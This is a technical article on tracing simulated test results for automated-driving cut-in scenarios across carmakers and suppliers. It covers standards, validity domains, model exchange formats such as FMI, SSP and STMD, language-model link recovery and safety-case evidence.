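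ISO 26262 covers only safety-related items and recommends links in both directions, so a company may show in another way that it has met its safety requirements. Automotive SPICE covers all items and requires links in both directions. Both standards apply to a cut-in test in which the radar fails halfway through, but only Automotive SPICE applies if nothing fails.

Neither standard prescribes how to create the links, and Maro and colleagues found many complaints that companies don't understand what kind of traceability they need. An engineer can meet the rule on test environments by recording "single-track model, version 4.1" without its validity domain. An assessor would probably accept this, but the record would be of little help if someone later questioned that domain.

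Sources disagree on how many links are worth their cost. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes a study that researchers had to abandon because the company's documents from different development phases were not linked. The paper nevertheless advises companies to be selective and to prioritize links between requirements and test cases. The car supplier that Maro and colleagues studied rejected selective links, because full traceability is mandatory for safety-critical products and the list of important requirements changes too fast. Everyone interviewed there thought traceability was expensive, but none had evidence of its value.

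### When a model is valid over a narrower range than stated

Suppose the cut-in requirement has 56 results: 40 from SiL, 12 from HiL and 4 from the proving ground. All 52 simulated runs used version 4.1 of a single-track model, which its supplier described as valid up to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s². New measurements show it is accurate only up to 2 m/s².

An engineer follows the links from version 4.1 of the vehicle model to every configuration that contained it, and from there to the test results. All 52 simulated results trace back to that version, so they are suspect. The four track results still stand because those tests used a real car instead of the model.

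The engineer then checks the highest lateral acceleration in each log. In 43 runs it never exceeded 2 metres per second squared, so these results remain valid. In the other nine, the system avoided the slower car by changing lanes in about three seconds, which requires 2π × 3.5 / 3² = 2.4 metres per second squared by the earlier formula. Only these nine have to be rerun, with a model valid in that range, such as the double-track model. Without the logged acceleration, the engineer could not tell which runs were affected and would have to repeat all 52.

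The logs can still be used to decide which runs to repeat, even though they come from the model now in doubt. While the simulated car stays below the new limit, the model is inside its domain and its figures can be trusted. Once the car passes the limit, the log only has to show that it did so. Runs that peaked just below the limit should also be repeated if the model's error could have hidden a breach. For example, if the model's lateral acceleration is accurate to 0.1, a run that peaked at 1.95 should be repeated.

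For one requirement, the time saved is trivial. At 30 seconds per run, 52 runs take 26 minutes and nine take less than five. But a vehicle model usually serves many requirements. If 300 requirements have the same pattern of results, 2,700 reruns are needed instead of 15,600. Suppose two of the nine were HiL runs. They would then occupy the bench for five hours instead of thirty, assuming it still has its old configuration. If another project has rebuilt it, restoring that configuration may take longer than the tests.

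The ten items that Heinkel and colleagues recommend include the model's version, so they would be enough to find the 52 results. They would not identify the nine, because the lateral acceleration belongs to the much larger body of data that a simulator produces during a run. Which of these data to keep depends on the changes a company expects.

| What changes | Results in doubt | What the log can settle |
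|---|---|---|
| The vehicle model's range shrinks | 52 | The lateral acceleration reduces the reruns to 9 |
| The required gap rises from 2 to 2.5 metres | 56 | The smallest gap gives a new verdict for each run, with no reruns |
| Tyre temperature turns out to matter, and nobody logged it | 52 | Nothing, so all 52 run again |
| The driving software changes | 56 | Little, because the new software may behave differently |

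The second row shows why it helps to store the log separately from the verdict, as Agrawal and colleagues do in their framework for drone tests. Engineers can check a recorded gap of 2.7 metres against a threshold of 2.5 metres, which they can't do if they have only a "pass" for a different threshold.

### Why the links break between partners

In the example, one company holds the requirement, the model and the logs, but in most projects three or four companies share them. Most of what is known about links between companies comes from interviews.

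For *Requirements Traceability across Organizational Boundaries* (2013), Rempel, Mäder and colleagues interviewed people from 17 companies and classified what partners need from shared links. The software company itemis has published a more detailed account of what appear to be the same interviews, which concern outsourced software in general. Maro and colleagues reviewed 24 earlier surveys and 245 other sources, including company brochures and blogs, then interviewed seven people in two departments of one of the world's largest car suppliers. Of the 22 problems they found in the literature, 17 also existed at the supplier, which had solved five and partly solved six.

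Wohlrab, Knauss and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative traceability management*, interviewed 24 people from 15 projects in Sweden and Germany, six of them in the car industry. They suspect that people with a positive attitude towards traceability were more likely to take part. The interviews show which problems practitioners notice, not how many links were missing or wrong. They also predate much of the current simulation work. Still, the same few causes come up repeatedly.

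**Suppliers rewrite requirements in their own terms.** A brake supplier cannot test whether a 2-metre gap remains after a cut-in, since the gap also depends on the radar and the computer. It has to write its own requirement, such as "full braking takes effect within 300 milliseconds of the command", and the reason for the number easily gets lost. The supplier may also measure from when its control unit receives the command, while the manufacturer measures from when the computer sends it. In that case, no one tests the delay between sending and receiving.

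A broken link shows up when the manufacturer shortens the time budget and the supplier's tests still pass, or when a reviewer asks where the 300 milliseconds come from and nobody knows. According to Maro and colleagues, suppliers often receive only part of the requirements, and some German car companies write some of them in German and others in English. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter, launched in 1998, because the mission specified metric units and a supporting program supplied imperial ones. Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, cite this as a mismatch that complete links might have exposed.

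**Tools and identifiers differ.** Wohlrab and colleagues interviewed 24 people, 14 of whom complained about links between tools. Maro and colleagues studied a supplier that used eight development tools, and its engineers copied identifiers between them by hand. When a manufacturer sent requirements with links that the supplier's tools could not read, the supplier had to recreate the links.

A typical symptom of broken links is a list of untested requirements that suddenly grows after an import, although nobody has deleted a test. Another is a spreadsheet that pairs one company's identifiers with the other's. In one project, keeping such a spreadsheet up to date was a full-time job. In the review by Maro and colleagues, 74 sources mention incompatible tools, more than any other problem. But tool vendors and consultants who sell integration wrote much of this literature. Wohlrab and colleagues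 found that working with other companies remained difficult even when everyone used the same tools.

Two companies that use the same scenario identifier may still run different tests. Experts told Beringhoff and colleagues that different simulators interpret the same scenario file differently, so both companies could report a pass for cut-in number 412 after simulating different cut-ins.

Suppliers often deliver a simulation model as a compiled program that the manufacturer can run but not read, because the equations and parameters would reveal trade secrets. The manufacturer can then trace a test result to a model file, but not to the equations and parameters inside it. It notices the problem when the same test case gives a different result after an update and none of its staff can explain why, or when an engineer wants to know whether the model covers wet roads and the supplier will not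 share the report that contains the answer.

Manufacturers also withhold documents from suppliers, and the supplier that Maro and colleagues visited had no real solution for linking to documents it could not see. Some manufacturers showed it selected fields of their requirements through a web page. For models, a supplier can keep its measurements secret and still state the version, the validity domain and a fingerprint of the file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes whenever they do.

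The manufacturer also has to be able to log the right quantities. If the sealed model outputs only position and speed, engineers can calculate lateral acceleration but not tyre slip. Unless the model outputs tyre slip too, they can't check whether a test stayed within a validity domain that refers to it.

**Parts are developed for assumed uses.** A radar supplier with many customers assumes what a typical car will need, then develops and tests the radar against those assumptions. ISO 26262 allows this and calls the result a "safety element out of context". The car manufacturer must later check that each assumption holds in its own car.

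If the manufacturer skips this check, the supplier's records look complete, but they end at assumed requirements that match nothing in the manufacturer's list. For example, the supplier might test the radar behind unpainted plastic, while the manufacturer mounts it behind a bumper with metallic paint, which weakens the signal. The radar passes all its tests but detects the other car late. Engineers first suspect a defect and take weeks to find the sentence about unpainted plastic in the manual.

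**Versions change at different times.** A supplier might receive version 3 of a requirement in January and test against it in May. Meanwhile, the manufacturer moves to version 4 in March and is using version 5 by the time the report arrives in July. The link between the report and the requirement looks intact, but the report covers version 3, not version 5.

Requirements tools can flag a link as "suspect" when its source or target has changed. This worked well at the supplier that Maro and colleagues studied, but it cannot flag a change in another company's database. In one project that Wohlrab and colleagues describe, each change to a customer's requirements called for a new export and import, but the links stayed the same. A software architect in another project thought that most wrong links arose when somebody changed a signal without telling the people whose requirements linked to it.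 There can also be too many warnings. If correcting a spelling mistake triggers the same warning as changing a braking limit, engineers soon dismiss the warnings.

**Nobody is responsible for the links between companies.** The same architect said that some people were responsible for breaking down the requirements and others for the software, but nobody for what lay between them. Only one of the 15 projects had a concept for end-to-end links. Developers usually create the links, but project managers or auditors use them, so developers see little benefit from the work. Suppliers are also reluctant because each serves several manufacturers and does not want a different system of links for each.

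A break in the links between two companies' requirements can stay hidden until an audit because each company's own figures show full coverage. Suppose the manufacturer sends 300 requirements and the supplier accepts 280, noting that the other 20 need discussion. The manufacturer marks all 300 as "covered by supplier". The supplier reports that it has tested 100% of its requirements, meaning the 280. Both statements are correct according to each company's own records, but 20 requirements have no test.

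According to itemis, customers use the links to decide whether a supplier has reached a milestone and can be paid. Suppliers use them to show that a reported bug is what the customer specified, or that they were not grossly negligent. Two interviewees said that customers would not even consider a contract without traceability. Because payment and liability can depend on these links, a supplier has good reason to keep thorough records but share only what the contract requires.

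### The development interface agreement

When a manufacturer gives safety-related development work to a supplier, Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires the two to make a development interface agreement. The agreement names a safety manager on each side and specifies which company performs each safety activity, who is responsible for it and who approves it. It also specifies which documents the companies exchange and which processes and tools they use so that their work fits together.

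For the cut-in, the agreement might make the brake supplier responsible for measuring brake delay and the manufacturer responsible for testing the whole car. The supplier would deliver a test report, and the manufacturer's safety manager would approve it. Assigning the work this way prevents each company from assuming that the other has tested the brakes with a broken cable.

The agreement does not have to cover the details that the 52 results depend on. It can list "test report" as a document to exchange without requiring the partners to record the version of the requirement with each result. It need not set deadlines for reporting a changed validity domain, or specify who keeps the logs and for how long. The partners can also leave out tests of a fault-free system, which include most cut-in tests. A firm that sells a simulator or a tyre model usually has no such agreement with the manufacturer,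 because it supplies a development tool and not a part of the car. ISO 26262 has separate rules for confidence in tools, but they don't make anyone responsible for the link between a model and the results that rely on it.

Companies can add what is missing. Simon (2025), in *6 Steps To Maintain ISO 26262 Traceability Across Automotive Suppliers*, an article from a company that sells traceability software, recommends contract clauses on the format of the links, their completeness and the dates for reviewing them. The checklist from itemis starts a step earlier and asks whether the partner has any reason to withhold the information. For the vehicle model in the example, the additional clauses could read like this:

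- The supplier states the validity domain of every model version in quantities that the manufacturer can log.
- If the supplier narrows a domain, it informs the manufacturer within five working days and lists the affected versions.
- The manufacturer keeps the logs for as long as a claim in the safety case relies on them.
- One named person at each company compares the two lists of requirements after every exchange and reports the differences.

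The last clause would have revealed the 20 missing requirements. Carrying it out takes perhaps an hour per exchange, but the work has to be assigned to someone.

### Recovering links with language models

Where links are missing, engineers have to compare documents by hand. A car industry partner of Niu and colleagues spends several weeks a year checking links between requirements. Researchers have tried for over twenty years to automate finding missing links or checking existing ones, at first by counting shared words and recently with large language models.

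As with simulated failures, a program's precision falls when it suggests wrong links, and its recall falls when it misses existing ones. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) gives recall more weight, because people who suspect that links are missing may have to search every possible pair. It uses the score

F₂ = 5 · P · R / (4 · P + R),

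where P is precision and R is recall. The more common score, F₁ = 2 · P · R / (P + R), treats the two equally.

Choosing between F₁ and F₂ can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose 100 links are missing. Program A makes 300 suggestions, of which 90 are right, and program B makes 55, of which 50 are right. B scores higher on F₁ (0.65 against 0.45), but A scores higher on F₂ (0.64 against 0.55). An engineer using A has to reject 210 wrong suggestions, while one using B still has 50 links to find, among 200,000 possible pairs if there are 500 requirements and 400 test cases.

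Practitioners in the car industry, by contrast, tend to value precision over recall. A team leader told Wohlrab and colleagues that no link was better than a wrong one, and the supplier that Maro and colleagues studied ruled out automatic methods because it uses the links for certification. The two views are compatible if an engineer reviews each suggested link. The suggestions then need high recall, and high precision matters only for links that enter the record unchecked.

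Niu and colleagues provide the most relevant figures for cars, using one project's requirements for trouble codes (the fault messages a garage reads from a car). For each pair of linked requirements, their program finds similar pairs that engineers have already judged right or wrong and gives them to a language model as examples. The model then decides whether the link is correct. It was right for 98.87% of 2,132 pairs.

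That figure makes the program look better than it is, because approving every link would have scored 90.4%. The percentages imply that 204 links were wrong. The program caught 190 of them, approved the other 14, and rejected ten correct links. The result is still strong, since the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, was right for only 79.55% of the pairs when it was given no examples.

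Testing the program on wording it has not seen is more informative about links between companies, since a supplier can meet such wording when it gets a new customer. The project's requirements followed four patterns. When the program had examples from only three patterns and was tested on the fourth, accuracy fell slightly, to 97.13%, but it now approved about a quarter of the wrong links. For one pattern, it approved about a third.

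Niu and colleagues also had the program look for missing links. Fixed rules first cut the candidates to 1,919 pairs, and the language model picked 502 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 429 were right. In the other 73, the program had confused the message that reports a fault with the one that switches the check on. An additional filter could probably remove most of these errors. The researchers did not check the rejected pairs, so the number of missed links is unknown.

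Trouble codes are an easy case, because their requirements follow loose templates and name the same messages. *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (2026) tests a program on a harder case, industrial requirements that contain both text and images. The program recovered 49 of 171 links, a recall of 28.7%. Its precision was 33.8%, so it made about 145 suggestions and roughly two out of three were wrong. An older method that reads only the text had an F₁ of 0.114, against 0.310 for the program. The requirements came from one system at one organisation, and newer language models may do better. With error rates like these, though, engineers have to check every suggestion and still search for the missing links.

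How well a method works also depends on the examples in the prompt. *TraceLLM* (2026) compares ways of choosing them, such as at random or by similarity, and tests the prompts on requirements from fields including healthcare and aerospace. A manufacturer could use its own confirmed links as examples, but a supplier's requirements will follow different patterns, and the examples come partly from the weeks of manual checking.

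Language models can help most where suppliers have rewritten requirements or the identifiers no longer match, because the text still exists on both sides. They can't help with a sealed model or a confidential requirement they aren't allowed to read. They also can't reconstruct missing records. A language model may correctly suggest that an old HiL result belongs to the cut-in requirement, but if the log is gone, the engineer still doesn't know whether the car stayed below 2 metres per second squared.

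*ReqToCode* (2026) similarly objects that all these methods work after the fact, and proposes building the links into the program code as developers write it. A test bench can do the same for results by storing the configuration and the log at the end of each run, so that no one has to remember to do it later. Heinkel and colleagues expected several simulation tools, including CarMaker, to record the basic items by 2026. Only a person can supply the other five items, and companies still have to agree on who does so.

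## Exchanging models and test evidence between companies

Companies can prevent many of these breaks by agreeing, before anyone builds a model, which records must come with it. Suppose the manufacturer of the highway system wants to simulate cut-ins in which a lorry drives beside the slower car and hides it from the radar. The manufacturer's own radar model loses objects at random, so it cannot reproduce this effect. The radar supplier can build a better model without revealing how the radar works.

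An order for "a radar model" would leave the supplier to guess what the model is for. The manufacturer therefore specifies the intended use and the validity domain (all entries are invented):

| Part of the order | Content |
|---|---|
| Real part | Front radar, version C, behind a bumper with metallic paint |
| Intended use | SiL tests of whether the system keeps 2 metres after a cut-in |
| Validity domain | Cars 5 to 80 metres ahead and up to 10 m/s slower, on dry roads, with or without a lorry beside them |
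| Average accuracy | The model first reports the car at most 0.03 s earlier than the real radar does |
| Long losses | The model loses the car for 0.3 s or longer at least 80% as often as the real radar, and at most twice as often |
| Evidence | A comparison with measurements that the supplier did not use to tune the model |

The 0.03 seconds come from the error budget. In the cut-in at 20 metres, the system has 0.7 metres to spare, and a detection 0.03 seconds too early makes the gap look 0.3 metres larger than it is.

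The average alone would be a poor criterion. Suppose the real radar loses the car for a full second in three out of 100 cut-ins, and the model matches it perfectly except that it never loses the car. The average difference is 0.03 seconds, so the model would pass on the average alone. But in those three cut-ins, the real gap shrinks by another 10 metres before the system reacts. The line on long losses rules out such a model.

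Both companies also have to mean the same thing by "first reports". If the supplier counts the first echo and the manufacturer counts the third consecutive echo, which confirms the object, their figures differ by 0.2 seconds at ten cycles per second. SET Level, a German research project on simulation for automated driving that ran from 2019 to 2022, therefore put an "agreement process" before the technical work, in which the partners settle legal terms, dates and content. *Schlussbericht SET Level* (2023), the final report from PROSTEP, a software and consulting company that took part, describes workshops in which five pairs of manufacturers and suppliers acted out such a collaboration. The workshops produced more than 300 comments, and one lesson was that partners should settle early what a request contains and define its terms in a shared glossary.

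### Formats for models, signals and requirements

The radar order involves several kinds of information, and a different open format suits each.

| Format | What it does | In the radar order |
|---|---|---|
| FMI (Functional Mock-up Interface) | Packages a model so that other tools can run it | The radar model |
| SSP (System Structure and Parameterization) | Describes how models are connected and set up | The links between radar, driving software and vehicle model |
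| OSI (Open Simulation Interface) | Carries sensor and traffic data | True positions going in, detected objects coming out |
| ReqIF (Requirements Interchange Format) | Transfers requirements as a file | The accuracy requirements |
| OSLC (Open Services for Lifecycle Collaboration) | Links items in different tools over the web | A link from a test to the current requirement |

With FMI, the supplier packs the model into a single file, a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU). It always contains a description of the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, and usually a compiled program. The manufacturer's simulator reads the description, passes the program its inputs at each time step and collects the outputs, while the equations stay hidden. More than 280 simulation tools support FMI, according to *The SSP Traceability Standard* (2026), a webinar announcement from NAFEMS, an international association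 for engineering simulation. A compiled program runs only on the operating systems it was built for, so the manufacturer's order should name them. For example, an FMU built only for Windows won't run on a Linux server meant to simulate thousands of cut-ins in parallel.

SSP describes a set of connected FMUs. An SSP package is a zip archive that describes which output feeds which input and can also contain parameter values, such as the radar's height above the road. The manufacturer can then reuse the same FMU in another car by changing one file. Without such a package, engineers copy values from documents by hand. Heinkel and colleagues list copying errors and mismatches between the specified and actual interface among the weak points of current practice.

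FMI specifies how values get into and out of a model but specifies little about what those values mean. OSI defines their meaning for driving simulations through common messages. The simulator sends the radar model a message with the true positions of all road users, and the model returns a message with the objects it has detected. Other messages carry commands for simulated road users. All three of SET Level's example simulations used OSI.

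A shared format does not prevent every misunderstanding. PROSTEP found that tools can check whether everyone has adopted a change in the number or type of values, but changes in meaning are much harder to catch. Suppose a supplier's own distance signal used to give the distance to the other car's rear bumper and now gives the distance to its centre. The signal is still in metres and the simulation runs, but a car 4.6 metres long now seems to be 2.3 metres further away. SET Level needed a formal procedure for interface changes early on, with a board that decided when each change took effect.

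The partners can either copy requirements or link to them. With ReqIF, the manufacturer exports the texts with their identifiers, and the supplier returns the file with a status for each one. In the earlier example of the 300 requirements, the file would mark the 20 that still needed discussion. But the copy is out of date as soon as the manufacturer changes a requirement. OSLC avoids this because a test in one tool holds the web address of the requirement in another. This only works if each company gives the other access to its systems, so OSLC is easier to use within a company than between two.

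### The seven phases of the Credible Simulation Process

SET Level developed the Credible Simulation Process to set out who has to record what, and when, because the formats do not determine this. The process builds on earlier work by SmartSE, a project group of prostep ivip, which is an association of manufacturers, suppliers, software firms and research institutes. According to prostep ivip's *Guard Rails for “Simulation Credibility Standards and Recommendation* (2024), the process starts when a decision-maker sends a simulation request and ends with a delivery to that person. In the example, a manager has to decide whether driving software 8.2 is ready for the test track.

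1. In the analysis phase, the simulation engineers work out the question with the product experts. Here, they want to know whether the software keeps 2 metres after the cut-in, even with a lorry alongside.
2. In the requirements phase, they derive what each part of the simulation must achieve, including the models, parameters, test cases and simulation environment. The limit of 0.03 seconds belongs here.
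3. In the design phase, they specify how to meet those requirements. Since the radar model has to reproduce merged echoes, they choose a physical model over a statistical one.
4. In the implementation phase, they build or obtain the parts, connect them and check the complete set-up. The order for the radar model goes out in this phase.
5. In the execution phase, they run the cut-ins and record the results.
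6. In the evaluation phase, they check whether the results are plausible and robust, for example whether the radar model stayed inside its validity domain.
7. In the fulfilment phase, they decide whether the results answer the manager's question.

Heinkel and colleagues stress that this is a logical order, not a waterfall. For example, if the supplier finds that its model is accurate only up to 60 metres instead of 80, the manufacturer returns to the requirements phase. If it can check the cut-ins between 60 and 80 metres another way, it accepts the model with the smaller domain and records why.

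The supplier follows a similar sequence, the Credible Modelling Process, from analysing the order to validating the model. According to PROSTEP, the companies in SET Level expected manufacturers to order only models from suppliers for now, not whole simulations. Companies therefore mainly send each other requests for models, and either side can make one. For example, the radar supplier might ask the manufacturer for a model of the painted bumper. Within a company, the full simulation request is still useful as a checklist of what the simulation team needs to know.

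When SET Level's teams later compared their first simulations with the process, they found that they had largely followed it without meaning to. The process mainly adds a written record, because the teams had not documented their work that way and much of what they knew had not been written down.

### What the STMD and SRMD files contain

The Modelica Association, which maintains FMI and SSP, created a file format for this record. Its *SSP Layered Standard Traceability*, released as version 1.0 on 29 August 2025, defines two files that matter for the radar order.

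The STMD file (Simulation Task Meta Data) records one simulation task. It has a part for each of the seven phases, with 28 steps in total, such as defining the model requirements or running the simulation. Each step has room for its input, procedure, output and rationale (why the work is done that way). A step or phase can have a status: drafted, defined, validated, approved, archived or retracted. If there are several status entries, the last one counts.

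An SRMD (Simulation Resource Meta Data) file describes a single resource, such as a model, a set of parameters or a map. It helps an engineer judge whether the resource is suitable without opening it. The file contains a name and optional details such as the version, the author and a checksum (a fingerprint of the resource). Everything else goes into freely chosen keyword-value pairs.

Version 1.0 supports decisions and simulations but has no separate file for a modelling task, although that is the kind of order companies actually place with each other. PMSF's *SSP Traceability Workflow Guide*, a draft guide from a software consultancy that works on the standard, uses the same file structure for both kinds of task. An invented extract from the supplier's delivery might then contain the following:

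| File | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| STMD, step "implement model" | Input | Order for the radar model, version 2; drawing of the painted bumper |
| | Procedure | Supplier's modelling guideline, version 5 |
| | Output | Radar model, release 1.3; validation report |
| | Rationale | "We left out rain because the order covers only dry roads." |
| | Status | Approved on 14 September 2026 by the head of sensor simulation |
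| SRMD for the radar model | Purpose | Detection of cars in cut-ins, for SiL tests |
| | Validity domain | 5 to 60 metres, up to 10 m/s slower, dry road |
| | Checksum | A code of 64 characters |

The rationale may be the most useful entry. Without it, someone who wants to use the model for a wet road a year later would have to find the person who built it.

The files are exchanged in an ordinary SSP package. The STMD file has a fixed location in a subfolder, while the SRMD file can be inside the FMU, next to it, or attached through the STMD file. A tool that supports SSP but not the traceability files can still open the package and run the model. If the partners have not yet described a complete system, they include an empty system description to keep the package valid.

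The supplier can write evidence into the STMD file, add it to the package as a separate file or link to its own database. Links avoid duplicate copies, and the database normally keeps track of versions. However, PMSF warns that links usually stop working once the file leaves the company, because the recipient has no access to the database. The validation report therefore belongs in the package. The STMD file can still record the address of the original so that the supplier's staff can find it.

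### How the recipient checks the delivery

The manufacturer can check the radar package in five steps, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. It computes the checksum of the FMU and compares it with the one in the SRMD file. The SRMD file has to be outside the FMU for this, since a file cannot contain its own checksum.
2. It checks which order the supplier answered. Every changed STMD file gets a new identifier, and a "derivation chain" lists the earlier files it came from. If the manufacturer has since raised the speed difference from 10 to 15 metres per second, the chain shows that the supplier was still working from the old order.
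3. It looks for contradictions between the status entries. For example, an implementation cannot sensibly be "validated" while its requirements are still "drafted".
4. It compares the stated validity domain and accuracy with the order, and reads the rationale entries for assumptions that don't fit its car.
5. It runs the model, first with reference inputs for which the supplier has included the expected outputs, then with cut-ins it has recorded itself and not shown to the supplier.

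The reference inputs show whether the model behaves the same in the manufacturer's simulator as in the supplier's. The manufacturer needs its own recordings to test whether the model matches a real radar, because both sets of reference outputs come from the model. If the model were wrong in one cut-in out of ten, 29 randomly chosen recordings would have a 95% chance of including at least one that it gets wrong. The manufacturer should also include enough cut-ins with a lorry alongside, since it ordered the model for those cases.

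A checksum protects against mix-ups but not against deliberate changes, because anybody who alters the model can compute a new one. The format therefore allows digital signatures, which link a file to whoever signed it. Signatures are optional, as is almost everything else. An STMD file needs only a format version, a name and an identifier. Even the entry "approved" needs only a date and a field for the person responsible, and that field may be blank. The contract therefore has to specify which fields the supplier must fill in.

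### Demonstrations and series development

FMI is well established, but the evidence for SSP Traceability consists mostly of demonstrations. Steinkirchner's *SmartSE project group shows traceability solution in action* describes a 2021 web seminar where four software companies passed one simulation task between them. They defined the task in PROSTEP's traceability tool TRACY, carried it out with tools from the other three companies and loaded the results back into TRACY. They then searched for every simulation that had used a particular model, the search the engineers needed when the single-track model's validity domain shrank. This was a prototype, and the companies were showing their own products.

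In SET Level, one industrial partner rebuilt one of the three example simulations three times, twice in commercial simulators and once in its own modular environment, and reported that standard interfaces greatly reduced the work. Another trial adapted TRACY to a company's process for simulating a brake system and ended with a live presentation to colleagues. Both trials took place inside companies and used the companies' own kinds of data, but neither was part of a car's development.

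In a September 2025 talk, Heinkel and colleagues demonstrated passing a component's interface and parameters from one tool to another without retyping. They marked some of these results as preliminary. Their closing slide listed "industrial application" as already available but did not name a project. In a July 2026 NAFEMS webinar, Hubertus Tummescheit, a board member of the Modelica Association, presented the exchange of requirements and credibility information for an electric powertrain, again as an example project.

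None of these accounts names a production car whose manufacturer and suppliers exchanged models with STMD files. This is not surprising, since the standard's first full version appeared in August 2025 and car projects usually choose their tools years before launch. Companies may also be using the standard without saying so.

More is known about how companies rate simulations. prostep ivip's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), by authors from Bosch, the supplier ZF and the consultancy UNITY, describes methods that the car industry already uses. This is evidence that companies assess their simulations, but not that they exchange the assessments in a standard format. The white paper proposes four levels of credibility, from showing a trend to replacing physical verification and validation. It also finds that many decision-makers still rely on physical tests even when meaningful simulation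 results exist, often because they have no clear criteria for judging those results.

### What the formats cannot do

An exchange format records claims about a model but does not ensure that they are true. Suppose the supplier measured the radar behind unpainted plastic but mistakenly wrote "painted bumper" in the report. The checksum would still match, the derivation chain would be correct and every step would be approved. Only the manufacturer's own recordings could reveal the error, by showing that the real radar behind the paint detects cars later than the model does. The Modelica Association acknowledges in the standard that good documentation does not guarantee a good process.

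The manufacturer can also examine how the supplier works. intacs, an organisation for training and certifying process assessors, has a working group on an assessment model for modelling and simulation, in the style of Automotive SPICE. Such an assessment would show whether the supplier regularly keeps tuning data and validation data apart, which the manufacturer can't tell from a single delivery. ISO/PAS 34506 can't replace this assessment because it does not cover individual models.

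The manufacturer cannot see inside the supplier's model, and testing it from outside can miss some effects. Suppose the manufacturer varies distance, speed difference, angle, lorry size and lorry position, with four values each. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 runs, or eight and a half hours at 30 seconds per run. If the four lorry positions are 10 metres apart, but the echoes from the two vehicles merge only when their rear ends are within a metre of each other, all 1,024 runs may miss the effect. The supplier could describe where such effects occur without revealing the equations. If the model supports an important safety claim, the two companies could also let an independent expert inspect it under a confidentiality agreement.

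Both companies have to adopt the formats and use them in the same way. If the supplier's tool ignores the traceability files, the model still runs, but the records may disappear when the tool saves a new package. The partners should therefore send a test package back and forth before the project starts. They also have to agree on keywords, since the standard has no dedicated field for a validity domain. If one company writes "maximum distance: 60" and the other company's program searches for "range", it will not find the entry.

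Common lists of terms help companies exchange models and test evidence. The MIC Core, a list of basic model data that prostep ivip and the French research institute IRT SystemX first released in 2023, gives one name to an item that other schemes call "license", "use-restrictions" or "distributionMarking". The two organisations' *SIC Core*, a draft from 2026, does the same for simulation requests and tasks. The draft is not yet binding, and it defines what each item means but not how a file has to store it.

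Keeping the records also takes time. Each of the 28 steps in an STMD file has fields for input, procedure, output and rationale, 112 in all. At five minutes per field, filling them in takes more than nine hours, or a little over two if templates and tools supply three quarters of the entries. Two hours is reasonable for a radar model that will support hundreds of requirements, but not for a ten-minute MiL run that checks an idea. Participants in SET Level wanted tools to fill in part of each request automatically and found that a prepared template made the process much easier to apply.

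The partners can also adjust how much they document to suit the decision the simulation will support. NAFEMS notes that the process was designed for automated driving, but users can reduce the effort for less critical work. For a study that only has to show a trend, the ten basic items that Heinkel and colleagues recommend may be enough. If the radar simulation is to replace track tests, the manufacturer will need the full record, including the validation report and the reasons for every simplification.

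## Judging the evidence for release and approval

Once the radar model has passed the manufacturer's checks, simulated cut-ins beside a lorry can count as evidence. The manufacturer then decides whether all the evidence together justifies selling the car. In Europe, Japan and many other markets, an approval authority must also agree before the car can be sold.

### How test results combine in a safety case

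Both decisions depend on the safety case. Engineers start with a broad claim, such as "the system handles cut-ins at least as safely as a careful driver", and divide it into narrower claims until a test result can support each one. Some teams draw the outcome in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that connects every claim to the arguments and evidence beneath it. For the cut-in, the narrower claims might include these:

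| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins closer than 20 metres are rare enough | Traffic recordings from highways in the ODD | Denser traffic than in the recordings |
| The software brakes in time in every listed cut-in | 10,000 SiL runs | A failure when a more accurate model repeats a run |
| The computer issues the brake command within 0.6 s | HiL runs under full load | A traffic jam with more vehicles than the bench simulated |
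| Full braking takes effect within 0.3 s of the command | Tests with the real brakes | Slower brakes on a cold day |
| The simulated gap is at most 0.3 m too large | Cut-ins run both in simulation and on the track | A larger error in harder braking |
| The list contains every important kind of cut-in | Driving on public roads | A new kind that appears after release |

The claims depend on each other. If the real brakes are slower than those simulated in the SiL runs, all 10,000 passes are in doubt. A list that only counts the passes at each test level would not show this.

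The weakest claim also limits the conclusion the others can support, as a calculation by Böde and colleagues shows. Suppose a car passes 10,000 randomly chosen cut-ins in simulation, but engineers have compared only 59 randomly chosen real cut-ins with their simulations. Even if all 59 match, up to 5% of the simulations may be wrong, so the manufacturer can claim only that the car handles about 95% of cut-ins. A million more simulated passes would hardly improve this figure, but another 59 matching real cut-ins would raise it to about 97.5%.

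### What to ask about a simulated result

An assessor, who may work for the manufacturer, a testing company or an authority, cannot check 10,000 runs one by one but can pick a few and ask where they come from. For example, the assessor might pick the line "Cut-in 412: pass, smallest gap 2.17 metres" from a test report.

| Question | Useful answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which requirement does it support? | Version 3, which demands a gap of 2 metres | "The cut-in requirement" |
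| Which configuration produced it? | Driving software 8.2, radar model 1.3, double-track model, with all parameters on file | "The current release" |
| Inside which validity domain? | Up to 60 metres and 10 m/s slower on dry roads, and the log shows that the run stayed inside | "Highway driving" |
| Validated against what? | Track runs with the new car, in which the simulated gap was up to 0.3 metres too large | A more detailed simulator that nobody has compared with a car |

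Even if an engineer can give all four useful answers for cut-in 412, the result doesn't support a pass. The 2.17-metre gap could be off by 0.3 metres, which makes it inconclusive, so the assessor should ask for a track test.

The answers also depend on the reliability of the people who give them. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the usual methods for rating simulations, including NASA's, for relying mostly on what developers report about their own work. This is a serious weakness when the model comes from a supplier. An assessor can reduce the problem by asking for the raw measurements behind a few answers, or by watching the manufacturer repeat an archived run. If the manufacturer cannot rebuild the configuration, the records in the trace chain are incomplete.

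### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The forum produced two texts with a common technical basis because its members belong to two different agreements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference:

- UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to an agreement from 1958, which the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. It is binding on the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals.
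- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to an agreement from 1998, whose members also include the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to turn it into national law.

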